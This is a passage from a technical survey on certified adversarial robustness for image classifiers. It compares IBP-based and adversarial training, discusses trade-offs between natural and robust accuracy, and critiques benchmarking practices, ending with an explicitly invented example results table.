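| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

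On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified training reduces accuracy by almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD and IBP networks have nearly the same adversarial accuracy, although their natural accuracies are 30 points apart. The PGD network classifies 42.8% of images correctly until they are attacked, compared with 13.0% for the IBP network. The IBP figure is lower mainly because that network already misclassifies so many images before any attack.

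### Weak attack or weak verifier

Only a valid counterexample or a sound proof can settle an undecided image. A counterexample shows that the earlier attack was too weak, and a proof shows that the earlier verifier was too weak. In the hundred-image example, further work found counterexamples for three of the eight undecided images and proved four robust, so a weak attack had left three undecided and a weak verifier had left four.

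When an image has been neither successfully attacked nor certified, the saved results can suggest whether to run the verifier longer or try a stronger attack. The worst margin m* lies between the verifier's lower bound and the smallest margin the attack found. If these are −0.05 and 0.60, and the lower bound was still rising when time ran out, a longer verifier run will probably produce a proof. If they are −4.0 and 0.02, and each batch of restarts finds a slightly smaller margin, a stronger attack is worth trying first. The −4.0 alone is only weak evidence that the image is vulnerable, since loose bounds are common even for robust images.

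Testing other radii can also help. If the verifier succeeds at 0.95ε and the attack first succeeds at 1.3ε, the image is probably robust at ε. If the attack first succeeds at 1.02ε and the verifier succeeds only up to 0.3ε, there may well be a counterexample just inside the ε-ball, where Tjeng and colleagues found PGD least reliable.

For a whole test set, the best approach is to draw a random sample of the undecided images and spend much longer trying to verify and attack each one. If this proves 30 of 100 images robust and finds adversarial examples for two, the original verifier was the main weakness on those 32. The other 68 remain undecided and may contain a different proportion of robust images, because easy proofs and easy counterexamples turn up first.

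### What the "≈0" shows

The PGD network's certified accuracy of "≈0" was measured on only ten images. It reflects missing proofs of robustness and does not establish whether counterexamples exist.

De Palma provides a larger sample from similar networks. He trained seven-layer networks with 10-step PGD and ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images, for up to 600 seconds per image.

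| Dataset and radius | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-10 results support "≈0", but the "≈0" for TinyImageNet could easily be wrong. With a certified accuracy of 17.4%, ten random images would include no certified ones about 15% of the time.

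The 17.4% is probably somewhat too high for the full test set. On the same 500 images, a network with certified training reached 32.6% certified accuracy, slightly more than its 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on the full set. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, so these 500 must be easier than average.

### Why adversarial training leaves networks hard to prove

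Adversarial training checks the loss only at the points that an attack finds, so it does not directly tighten the bounds that a verifier computes. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty of verifying adversarially trained networks to their loose bounds.

Two tiny networks show how this can happen. Each has one input x, which may change by up to ε:

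- Network A copies x into two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and outputs h₁ − 0.9h₂.
- Network B has one neuron, h₁ = x, and outputs 0.1h₁.

Networks A and B both compute 0.1x, so every attack has the same effect on both, and their adversarial training loss is the same. If the input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most 0.1ε. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives this bound for network B, but for network A it adds the two neurons' ranges and gives 1.9ε.

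Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this looseness with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest correct output interval divided by the width of IBP's interval. It is 1 for network B and 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, for network A. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two widths are proportional to

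|W₂W₁| and |W₂||W₁|

Positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value is taken in the first expression, but not in the second. In deep linear networks with random initial weights, tightness provably falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. IBP training then raises it almost to 1, whereas training methods that don't use IBP barely change it.

Linear relaxation would give exact bounds for network A because it accounts for the cancellation. But unstable ReLU neurons loosen linear relaxation bounds too, and adversarially trained networks usually have more of these neurons than networks trained for certification.

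Stronger attacks during training help a little. In their 2024 work on certified training as a defence against attacks, De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss fell as the number of attack steps rose, but IBP still could not certify any test images for their networks trained with 10-step PGD.

### Why certified training costs natural accuracy

IBP training tightens the bounds by restricting the weights. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction. The 2023 paper on IBP training proves that if IBP is exact and no weights are zero, then for any two inputs and any two outputs, the signs of three of the four connections between them determine the sign of the fourth.

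Such a network cannot have one output that adds two pixels and another that subtracts them. With ten inputs and ten outputs, training can set only 19 of the 100 signs independently. This severely restricts a classifier, which has to respond to contrasts between pixels as well as to their sum.

Networks don't need exact IBP bounds to be certifiable, since a stronger verifier can complete the proof. Mao and colleagues found that, at small radii, certified accuracy rose steadily as propagation tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At large radii they found no such clear pattern, but tightness was much higher overall. A wider ball widens every interval, so the network needs more regularization to keep the bounds useful. In their best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, the IBP loss had a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

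Reducing the regularization raised both natural and certified accuracy at first, but beyond some point certified accuracy fell sharply while natural accuracy kept rising.

IBP training also switches off many neurons, but this cannot fully explain the lost accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had even fewer active neurons than the IBP network, yet their natural accuracy was higher.

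### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds lowered certified accuracy, although tighter bounds should help if loose ones force strong regularization. They trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. Tightness is how much each relaxation could certify on a network with ordinary training, summed over a range of radii, so a higher value means a tighter relaxation.

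| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation is provably tighter than IBP. The researchers proved that a perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox, so the problem must lie in training.

They found two causes. First, some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], CROWN uses 0 as its lower line if −l ≥ u, and the input z itself otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower line at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect such a jump. The second cause is sensitivity, where the bound depends on the weights in such a complicated way that the slope poorly predicts how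 the loss will change, even over a short step. IBP has neither problem.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to remove these obstacles by smoothing the loss. In their 2025 benchmark, Mao and colleagues still describe IBP as the most effective approximation for training.

Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with interval bound propagation (IBP) can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The accuracy lost to certified training may therefore reflect the limits of current optimization. The proof does not establish how large such networks must be or whether gradient descent would find them.

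### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Certified training occasionally produces higher adversarial accuracy than PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues report 36.11% for SABR and 35.93% for PGD, a difference of 18 test images. EDAC is higher than both, at 42.48%.

The PGD baseline also looks weak. Other networks of the same seven-layer type reached 41.62% in De Palma's tests and an average of 40.14% in the 2024 work by De Palma and colleagues. So there is little evidence that certified training defends better against attacks at this radius.

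At larger radii the evidence is stronger. De Palma and colleagues tuned certified training specifically for accuracy under AutoAttack, instead of for certified accuracy. One of their methods, Exp-IBP, combines the two losses by multiplication:

loss = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, averaged over five runs. N-FGSM is a single-step attack with added noise, and Exp-IBP also used this attack for its adversarial loss.

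| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, pure IBP training beats 10-step PGD training by 1.6 points in adversarial accuracy, although it uses no attacks. IBP can certify 16.56% of the images, so a stronger attack could lower its adversarial accuracy only slightly. Its lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, and at 8/255 IBP is more than ten points behind.

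These accuracies are very low, however. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10% at any radius. Changes of 16/255 can also alter the label people would give an image, so having the higher accuracy at 24/255 has limited practical value.

Certified training can prevent catastrophic overfitting. At a perturbation radius of 24/255, N-FGSM training fails almost completely, while Exp-IBP, which adds the IBP loss to the same single-step attack, reaches 14.79% accuracy under attack. On a deeper network, Exp-IBP beat 5-step PGD at that radius and took less time to train. But tuning for that radius greatly reduced accuracy under attack at 12/255, and multi-step PGD remained better on CIFAR-100. Maximizing accuracy under AutoAttack also lowered natural accuracy considerably.

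### Whether the loss of natural accuracy is unavoidable

Mao and colleagues got a natural accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. At 2/255, PGD training lowers this by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the corresponding drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points. Most of the drop in the certified networks is therefore beyond what adversarial training causes. The theoretical dispute is about robustness itself, so it bears mainly on the smaller drop from PGD training.

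Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals η times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all d predicts it with 99.9% accuracy.

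An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. With d = 10,000, this takes a change of only 0.06 per feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Using only the strong feature gives 95% for both.

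The proof is correct, but the conflict depends on how the example is built. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and reach 100% on both measures. The conflict also requires a ball large enough to turn one class's weak features into the other's.

In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues divided robust error into natural error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right but that have a counterexample within the perturbation ball, so it equals natural accuracy minus true robust accuracy. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's output changes within that ball. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness.

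Natural and robust accuracy can conflict when two classes alternate along a line in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has 100% natural accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because every point lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. This example requires the classes to be very close together.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are much further apart. On CIFAR-10, they found that any two images from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in some colour value. Balls of radius 8/255 around two images can overlap only if the images differ by at most 0.063 in every colour value, so balls around images of different classes never overlap. A classifier could therefore in principle have perfect natural and robust accuracy. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods that produce insufficiently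 smooth classifiers or generalize poorly.

This answers the two artificial examples well, but it proves only that a suitable classifier exists. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to the nearest possible input of each class, and nobody knows all possible inputs. Learning a good approximation from 50,000 training images may still require a compromise. A larger collection could also contain pairs of images that are closer together.

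A label can also be wrong for part of the ball around its image, even when the dataset's images from different classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues found a distance of about 0.74 between MNIST classes, more than twice the perturbation limit ε = 0.3. Yet within that limit, Tramèr and colleagues could change the digit that people saw in some test images.

Zhang and Sun argue that even the best possible classifier can reach only a limited certified accuracy. They start from the Bayes error, the error that remains because some pictures could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness spreads each picture's label over the ball around it. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels conflict, so the Bayes error of the resulting distribution is at least as large as before. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, compared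 with the 62.84% that SABR had reached by 2023.

The theorem that the Bayes error cannot fall is sound, but the 67.49% figure depends on an estimate of how CIFAR-10 pictures are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which replaces each known picture with a small cloud of probability. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of these clouds. If the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues found, balls of radius 2/255 around pictures from different classes do not overlap, so the labels do not conflict.

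Some of Zhang and Sun's results also use a stricter definition of robustness than the usual test. Under that definition, a picture with even a small chance of belonging to a second class is impossible to classify robustly. A test set gives each picture only one label, so a network can still get credit for such a picture. Zhang and Sun recognize this difference and derive a separate formula for the usual definition, but that formula also requires knowing the distribution.

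The network by Bartoldson and colleagues makes the 67.49% limit on true robust accuracy at 2/255 look doubtful. It has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a radius four times as large. If the limit holds, AutoAttack must have missed counterexamples within 2/255 for more than 6% of the test images. That is possible, since no verifier has settled the question, but it would be a large failure for such a strong set of attacks.

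Even a correct limit on robust accuracy would not prove that natural accuracy must fall. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the class changes at 0.5, and ε is 0.05. No classifier can have more than 90% robust accuracy, but one that switches at exactly 0.5 has 90% robust accuracy and 100% natural accuracy.

Better training has recovered some of the lost accuracy. De Palma trained certified networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network, a technique called distillation. Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, this raised natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.03% to 70.62% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one point and the other two hardly changed. The earlier networks were therefore not at a fundamental limit, at least at the smaller radius, but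 it is unknown how much more accuracy can be recovered.

### Images certified for none of the networks

Different certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks the verifier could certify on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At 2/255, it could certify none of the six on 2,350 images. The networks failed on 38.9% of images on average, so if their failures had been independent, all six would have failed on only 0.389⁶ of the images, or about 35. At 8/255, all six failed on 5,206 images, compared with 766 expected under independence.

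The verifier does not cause most of these failures. The IBP network has only 11 undecided images at 2/255, so it must misclassify at least 2,339 of the 2,350 shared failures, either before an attack or at a known counterexample.

Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently harder than others, and that training might work better if it started with the easy ones. Networks with different architectures also tend to leave the same images uncertified. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a five-layer IBP network had 771 uncertified images and a seven-layer one had 620. The two sets had 526 images in common, compared with 48 expected by chance. But all these networks were trained on the same images with related methods, so some of the shared failures may come from the training rather than the images.

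The same counts provide another test of Zhang and Sun's limit. Each of the other 7,650 CIFAR-10 images, 76.5% of the total, has a certificate from at least one of the six networks. If 32.51% of the images were impossible for any classifier to classify robustly, the six networks together could not have certificates for more than 67.49%. A limit on any single network could still hold, because a network might have to lose certificates for some images to gain them for others. The best of the six, MTL-IBP, has certificates for 6,441 images, or 64.41%.

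## Comparing training methods fairly

Papers on certified training usually claim that a new method certifies more images than earlier ones. Retraining and verifying the earlier networks takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often copy the old results from the original papers. Mao and colleagues criticize this practice because the copied figures may come from a different verifier or time limit, and because researchers tend to tune the older methods too little. Either problem can create a difference as large as the reported improvement.

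### Old figures from weaker verifiers

When Mark Müller and colleagues introduced SABR in 2023, they ran the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB on earlier networks as well as their own. Changing only the verifier raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 54.0% to 58.2%.

SABR's certified accuracy was 62.84%, so its lead over CROWN-IBP is 8.8 points with the old, copied figure but 4.6 points with the new one.

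The old 54.0% is still a valid lower bound, but comparing it with a figure from a stronger verifier is misleading. A fairer comparison runs the new verifier on the old network, because a weak verifier favours networks trained with its own bounds. This requires no retraining if the researchers published the network's weights.

### Under-tuned baselines

Certified training depends on many hyperparameters, which researchers set before training, such as the learning rate, the weight of the IBP loss and the number of epochs over which the training radius grows to its full size. If researchers tune their own method carefully but leave older ones at their published settings, the comparison partly measures how much tuning each method received.

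Mao and colleagues retrained six certified methods in one code base, with the same network design and the same verifier. They found that the published settings often led to overfitting, so they adjusted a penalty on large weights until the results on training and validation images roughly matched. The table shows by how many points of certified accuracy the best recent method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) beat plain IBP training.

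| Dataset and radius | Lead in the original papers | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

For MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues describe the change as a drop in the relative reduction of certified error, from 8.15% to 2.48%. They calculate the first figure as 6.90/6.38 − 1, from certified errors of 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best recent method. The more usual calculation, which divides by IBP's error, gives 7.5% and 2.4%. The lead shrinks from 52 test images to 15.

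The newer methods are therefore clearly better for colour photographs at small radii, where they kept most of their lead, but they kept very little of it at the larger radii.

The retuning changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change raised accuracy. IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99%, but the older figure came from an incomplete verifier. The retrained network reaches 54.22% when verified with IBP alone, so roughly half of the improvement comes from the verifier and half from better training.

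### One point from a trade-off

A fair search for good settings still needs a definition of "good". The original paper on MTL-IBP reported 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. After retuning, Mao and colleagues got 78.82% and 64.41%. Their network is 1.17 points better on certified accuracy, but the original network is 0.12 points better on the sum of natural and certified accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Mao's team tuned for certified accuracy and the original team tuned for the sum.

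One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. Neither MTL-IBP network dominates the other. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the whole front of each method instead of one network. They did this for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using an automatic search:

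1. Train ten networks with random settings and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each accuracy from the settings and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Use the model to choose the settings that should improve the front most, and train a network with them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 trained networks.
5. Run the whole search three times with different random seeds and merge the fronts.
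6. Run a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the networks on the merged front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Step 3 measures improvement by the area under the front. One network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy covers an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second network with 76% natural and 64% certified accuracy adds 0.76 × 0.04, or about 0.03.

Complete verification of all 300 networks would take too long, so the search uses incomplete verifiers (IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN) instead. The complete verifier runs only at the end. If the front has more than five networks, the complete verifier checks one from each group with nearly identical results.

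### Which method leads where

The next table gives the two ends of each method's front on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows natural and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | 2/255, highest natural | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest natural | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
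| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined front of all four methods. SABR leads when natural accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods have points on the front. The two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, lead at high natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP lead at high certified accuracy, all by modest margins.

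The results on MNIST at radius 0.3 are similar. IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 93.73% and SABR 93.55%. The newer methods no longer have the small lead they kept after the earlier retuning. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

On TinyImageNet, the search changed SABR's results most. In the earlier benchmark, SABR had 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy, almost seven percentage points behind MTL-IBP on certified accuracy. After the search, one SABR network had 40.61% natural and 28.86% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP still leads on certified accuracy, with 30.67%, but SABR is now less than two points behind and slightly ahead on natural accuracy.

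### The CROWN-IBP case

The search improved the CROWN-IBP baseline on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mao and colleagues had reported 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy. The search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%, gains of 8.7 and 3.8 percentage points.

Much of this seems to come from a setting that earlier researchers had dropped. In its original form, CROWN-IBP mixes two losses:

loss = κ × (natural loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the verifier's bounds)

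Later work set κ to 0, so only the bounds counted. In the best network from the search, κ started at 0.85 and fell only to about 0.75, so most of the weight stayed on the natural loss. The earlier benchmark used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately, but Kaulen and colleagues trained without it. The gain therefore reflects a change of loss as well as better tuning.

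Their software is unlikely to be the cause, because when they retrained IBP and MTL-IBP with the published settings for 2/255, both accuracies were within 1.3 points of the original figures.

Even a benchmark designed to be fair can therefore leave a baseline under-tuned. Müller and colleagues' re-verification was an earlier sign of this. The older CROWN-IBP network had a natural accuracy above 71% and, with MN-BaB, a certified accuracy of 58.2%, both higher than the retuned network's.

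### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose hyperparameters by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main study to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones.

The researchers then measured the effect of tuning on the test set for CIFAR-10. They set aside a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, repeated the search on it and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the Pareto front tuned on the test set strictly dominated the one tuned on the validation set for every method. At 8/255, it did so in most cases. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks would do on new images.

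Reporting the best result from many networks can overstate certified accuracy. Suppose 300 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 64%. On 10,000 test images, each measured figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 300 would look about 1.4 points better than it is. The real effect should be smaller, because the networks succeed on largely the same images.

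Some of the gap may come from the smaller training set rather than the bias. Setting aside 20% of the images leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, which usually lowers accuracy. Retraining with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

Tuning on the test set leaves each certificate valid for its network and image, but the share of certified images then overestimates the share for new images. The effect on rankings may be smaller, since most papers have the same bias. However, a method with more settings, or one whose developers tried more of them, has more chances to score well by luck. If only the new method was tuned extensively on the test set, a lead of a few tenths of a point over an older method is weak evidence that it is better.

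### Time limits and the cost of a fair comparison

For the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the searches took about 880 hours and the final verification about 3,880 hours, a total of more than six months on a single H100 GPU. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that such long running times could restrict this research to groups with large computing resources.

Shorter time limits reduce verification time. With 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, verifying the MTL-IBP front took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and verifying the SABR front took 227 instead of 1,585. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold. On CIFAR-10, the fronts contained mostly the same networks as with the longer limit. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the verification time.

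A longer time limit still raises certified accuracy, so they recommend short limits for choosing networks and long ones for the results reported in a paper. They also suggest that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

Reducing the number of trials is riskier. Fifty trials per run were often enough, but for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 the area under the front still grew by 2.9% in the last 25 of the 100 trials.

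If someone has already tuned a method's settings, others can get a front by training far fewer networks. Kaulen and colleagues took the published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, the weight of the IBP loss, over 20 values, which required 20 trained networks instead of 300. Under incomplete verification, the resulting front was close to the one from the full search, though the full search did somewhat better in places at 2/255.

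### Objections to the search

The stand-in for certified accuracy is the weakest part of the method. Kaulen and colleagues checked whether incomplete and complete verification rank the networks on each front in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.76. It was 1.00 for IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet.

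The low correlations are for methods that rely on branch-and-bound for many of their certificates. The search also rejects networks whose certified accuracy under the stand-in is below a minimum, which is 40% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so it could miss a network that only a complete verifier can certify well. This would put SABR and MTL-IBP at a disadvantage, so the search may underestimate their lead at small radii. However, the correlations cover only networks already on a front, whose results are often so similar that a small difference can change their order.

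Another problem is that the search trains each configuration once, so a lucky random seed can put a network on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the 2/255 configurations with three seeds, some dominated others on average, so the set no longer formed a front. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from published results as insignificant. By that standard, MTL-IBP's 0.12-point lead over SABR in certified accuracy at 2/255 is insignificant.

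Short time limits may also favour small networks, because wide networks take longer to verify. Kaulen and colleagues mention this risk in their comparison of five network sizes, which allowed 300 seconds per image. The wide version of CNN-7 did very well, but smaller networks also reached the front for every method, and some of these might not stay there with a longer limit. Even 1,000 seconds was too short to determine which of the standard and wide CNN-7 networks from the 2026 competition has the higher true robust accuracy.

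The fronts also leave out adversarial accuracy, so they do not separate broken images from undecided ones.

### Two methods from 2026

De Palma's distillation method, CC-DIST, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, both train a certified network, the student, with help from an adversarially trained teacher. The CC-DIST student imitates the teacher's internal features, while the AD-CERT student learns to give an attacked picture the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The two papers differ in how they tested their methods:

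| | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | OVAL | α,β-CROWN |
| Time limit per image | 600 seconds | 1,000 seconds, of which at most 400 for branch-and-bound |
| Tuning | on the evaluation images | light, by hand |
| Main baseline | CC-IBP, retrained in the same code | mostly results from Mao and colleagues |
| Training runs | six, with 95% intervals | one, plus a three-run test at 8/255 |

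De Palma's comparison of CC-DIST with CC-IBP is well controlled. CC-IBP is a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes attacked scores with IBP bounds before computing the loss, and CC-DIST adds the teacher to it. Both use the same code and verifier. On TinyImageNet, De Palma first strengthened the CC-IBP baseline by finding better settings than the published ones. CC-DIST still raised natural accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%, and the intervals do not overlap. However, De Palma chose the teacher according to how well the CC-DIST student did, a tuning step that CC-IBP lacks because it has no teacher.

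The next table compares the published results of both methods with those of networks from the search by Kaulen and colleagues. Each cell gives natural and certified accuracy in percent. The CC-DIST figures come from one of the six runs.

| Dataset and radius | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | SABR after search | MTL-IBP after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
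| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet among the methods they compared, but the retuned baselines exceed it. The SABR network has higher natural and certified accuracy than AD-CERT, and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher, though its natural accuracy is 0.3 points lower. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT keeps a small lead over both in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-DIST has higher natural accuracy than any network the search found.

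However, this comparison is unfair to the new methods. The SABR and MTL-IBP networks come from 300 trials per method, judged on the test images, while AD-CERT had only light tuning. A search of the same size might improve both new methods.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same code, teacher, settings and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-DIST reached 59.80%, almost five points below its published result. But the shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT and may suit it better than CC-DIST. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap.

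The retrained CC-DIST network resisted attacks about as well as the networks from De Palma's own runs, with 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with their average of 70.62%. Most of the drop is therefore in what the verifier could prove. Running α,β-CROWN on one of the trained networks that De Palma released would show how much of the drop is due to the verifier.

At 8/255, the evidence for AD-CERT is stronger. Over three runs with shared code, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78%, compared with 34.68% for CC-DIST and 35.05% for MTL-IBP. It also outperformed CC-DIST with each of four teachers.

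All these methods train ordinary ReLU networks. SortNet, which is built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy there is more than four points higher than AD-CERT's. At 2/255 it is far behind, with 67.72% natural and 56.94% certified accuracy. A paper that compares only ReLU networks should therefore limit its claims to them.

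### A results table that permits comparison

The following example uses invented figures to show what a paper could report when it compares an older training method with a newer one. The first table lists the test conditions.

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Images | all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, none of them used for tuning |
| Perturbation ball | ℓ∞, radius 2/255 on pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Network | CNN-7 with ReLU neurons for both methods |
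| Tuning | 100 trials per method, judged on 10,000 held-out training images |
| Final training | three chosen configurations per method, on all 50,000 training images, three seeds each |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, then any counterexamples from the verifier |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, 100 seconds per image on one H100 GPU |
| Published files | weights of all 18 networks, and the result and running time for every image |

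The second table gives each result as a percentage of all test images, averaged over the three seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Configuration | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, highest natural | 80.9 | 68.4 | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Older method, middle | 79.2 | 67.6 | 62.9 ± 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Older method, highest certified | 76.8 | 65.9 | 63.6 ± 0.2 | 2.3 |
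| Newer method, highest natural | 82.5 | 69.6 | 60.9 ± 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Newer method, middle | 80.8 | 68.9 | 63.1 ± 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Newer method, highest certified | 77.0 | 66.0 | 63.5 ± 0.3 | 2.5 |

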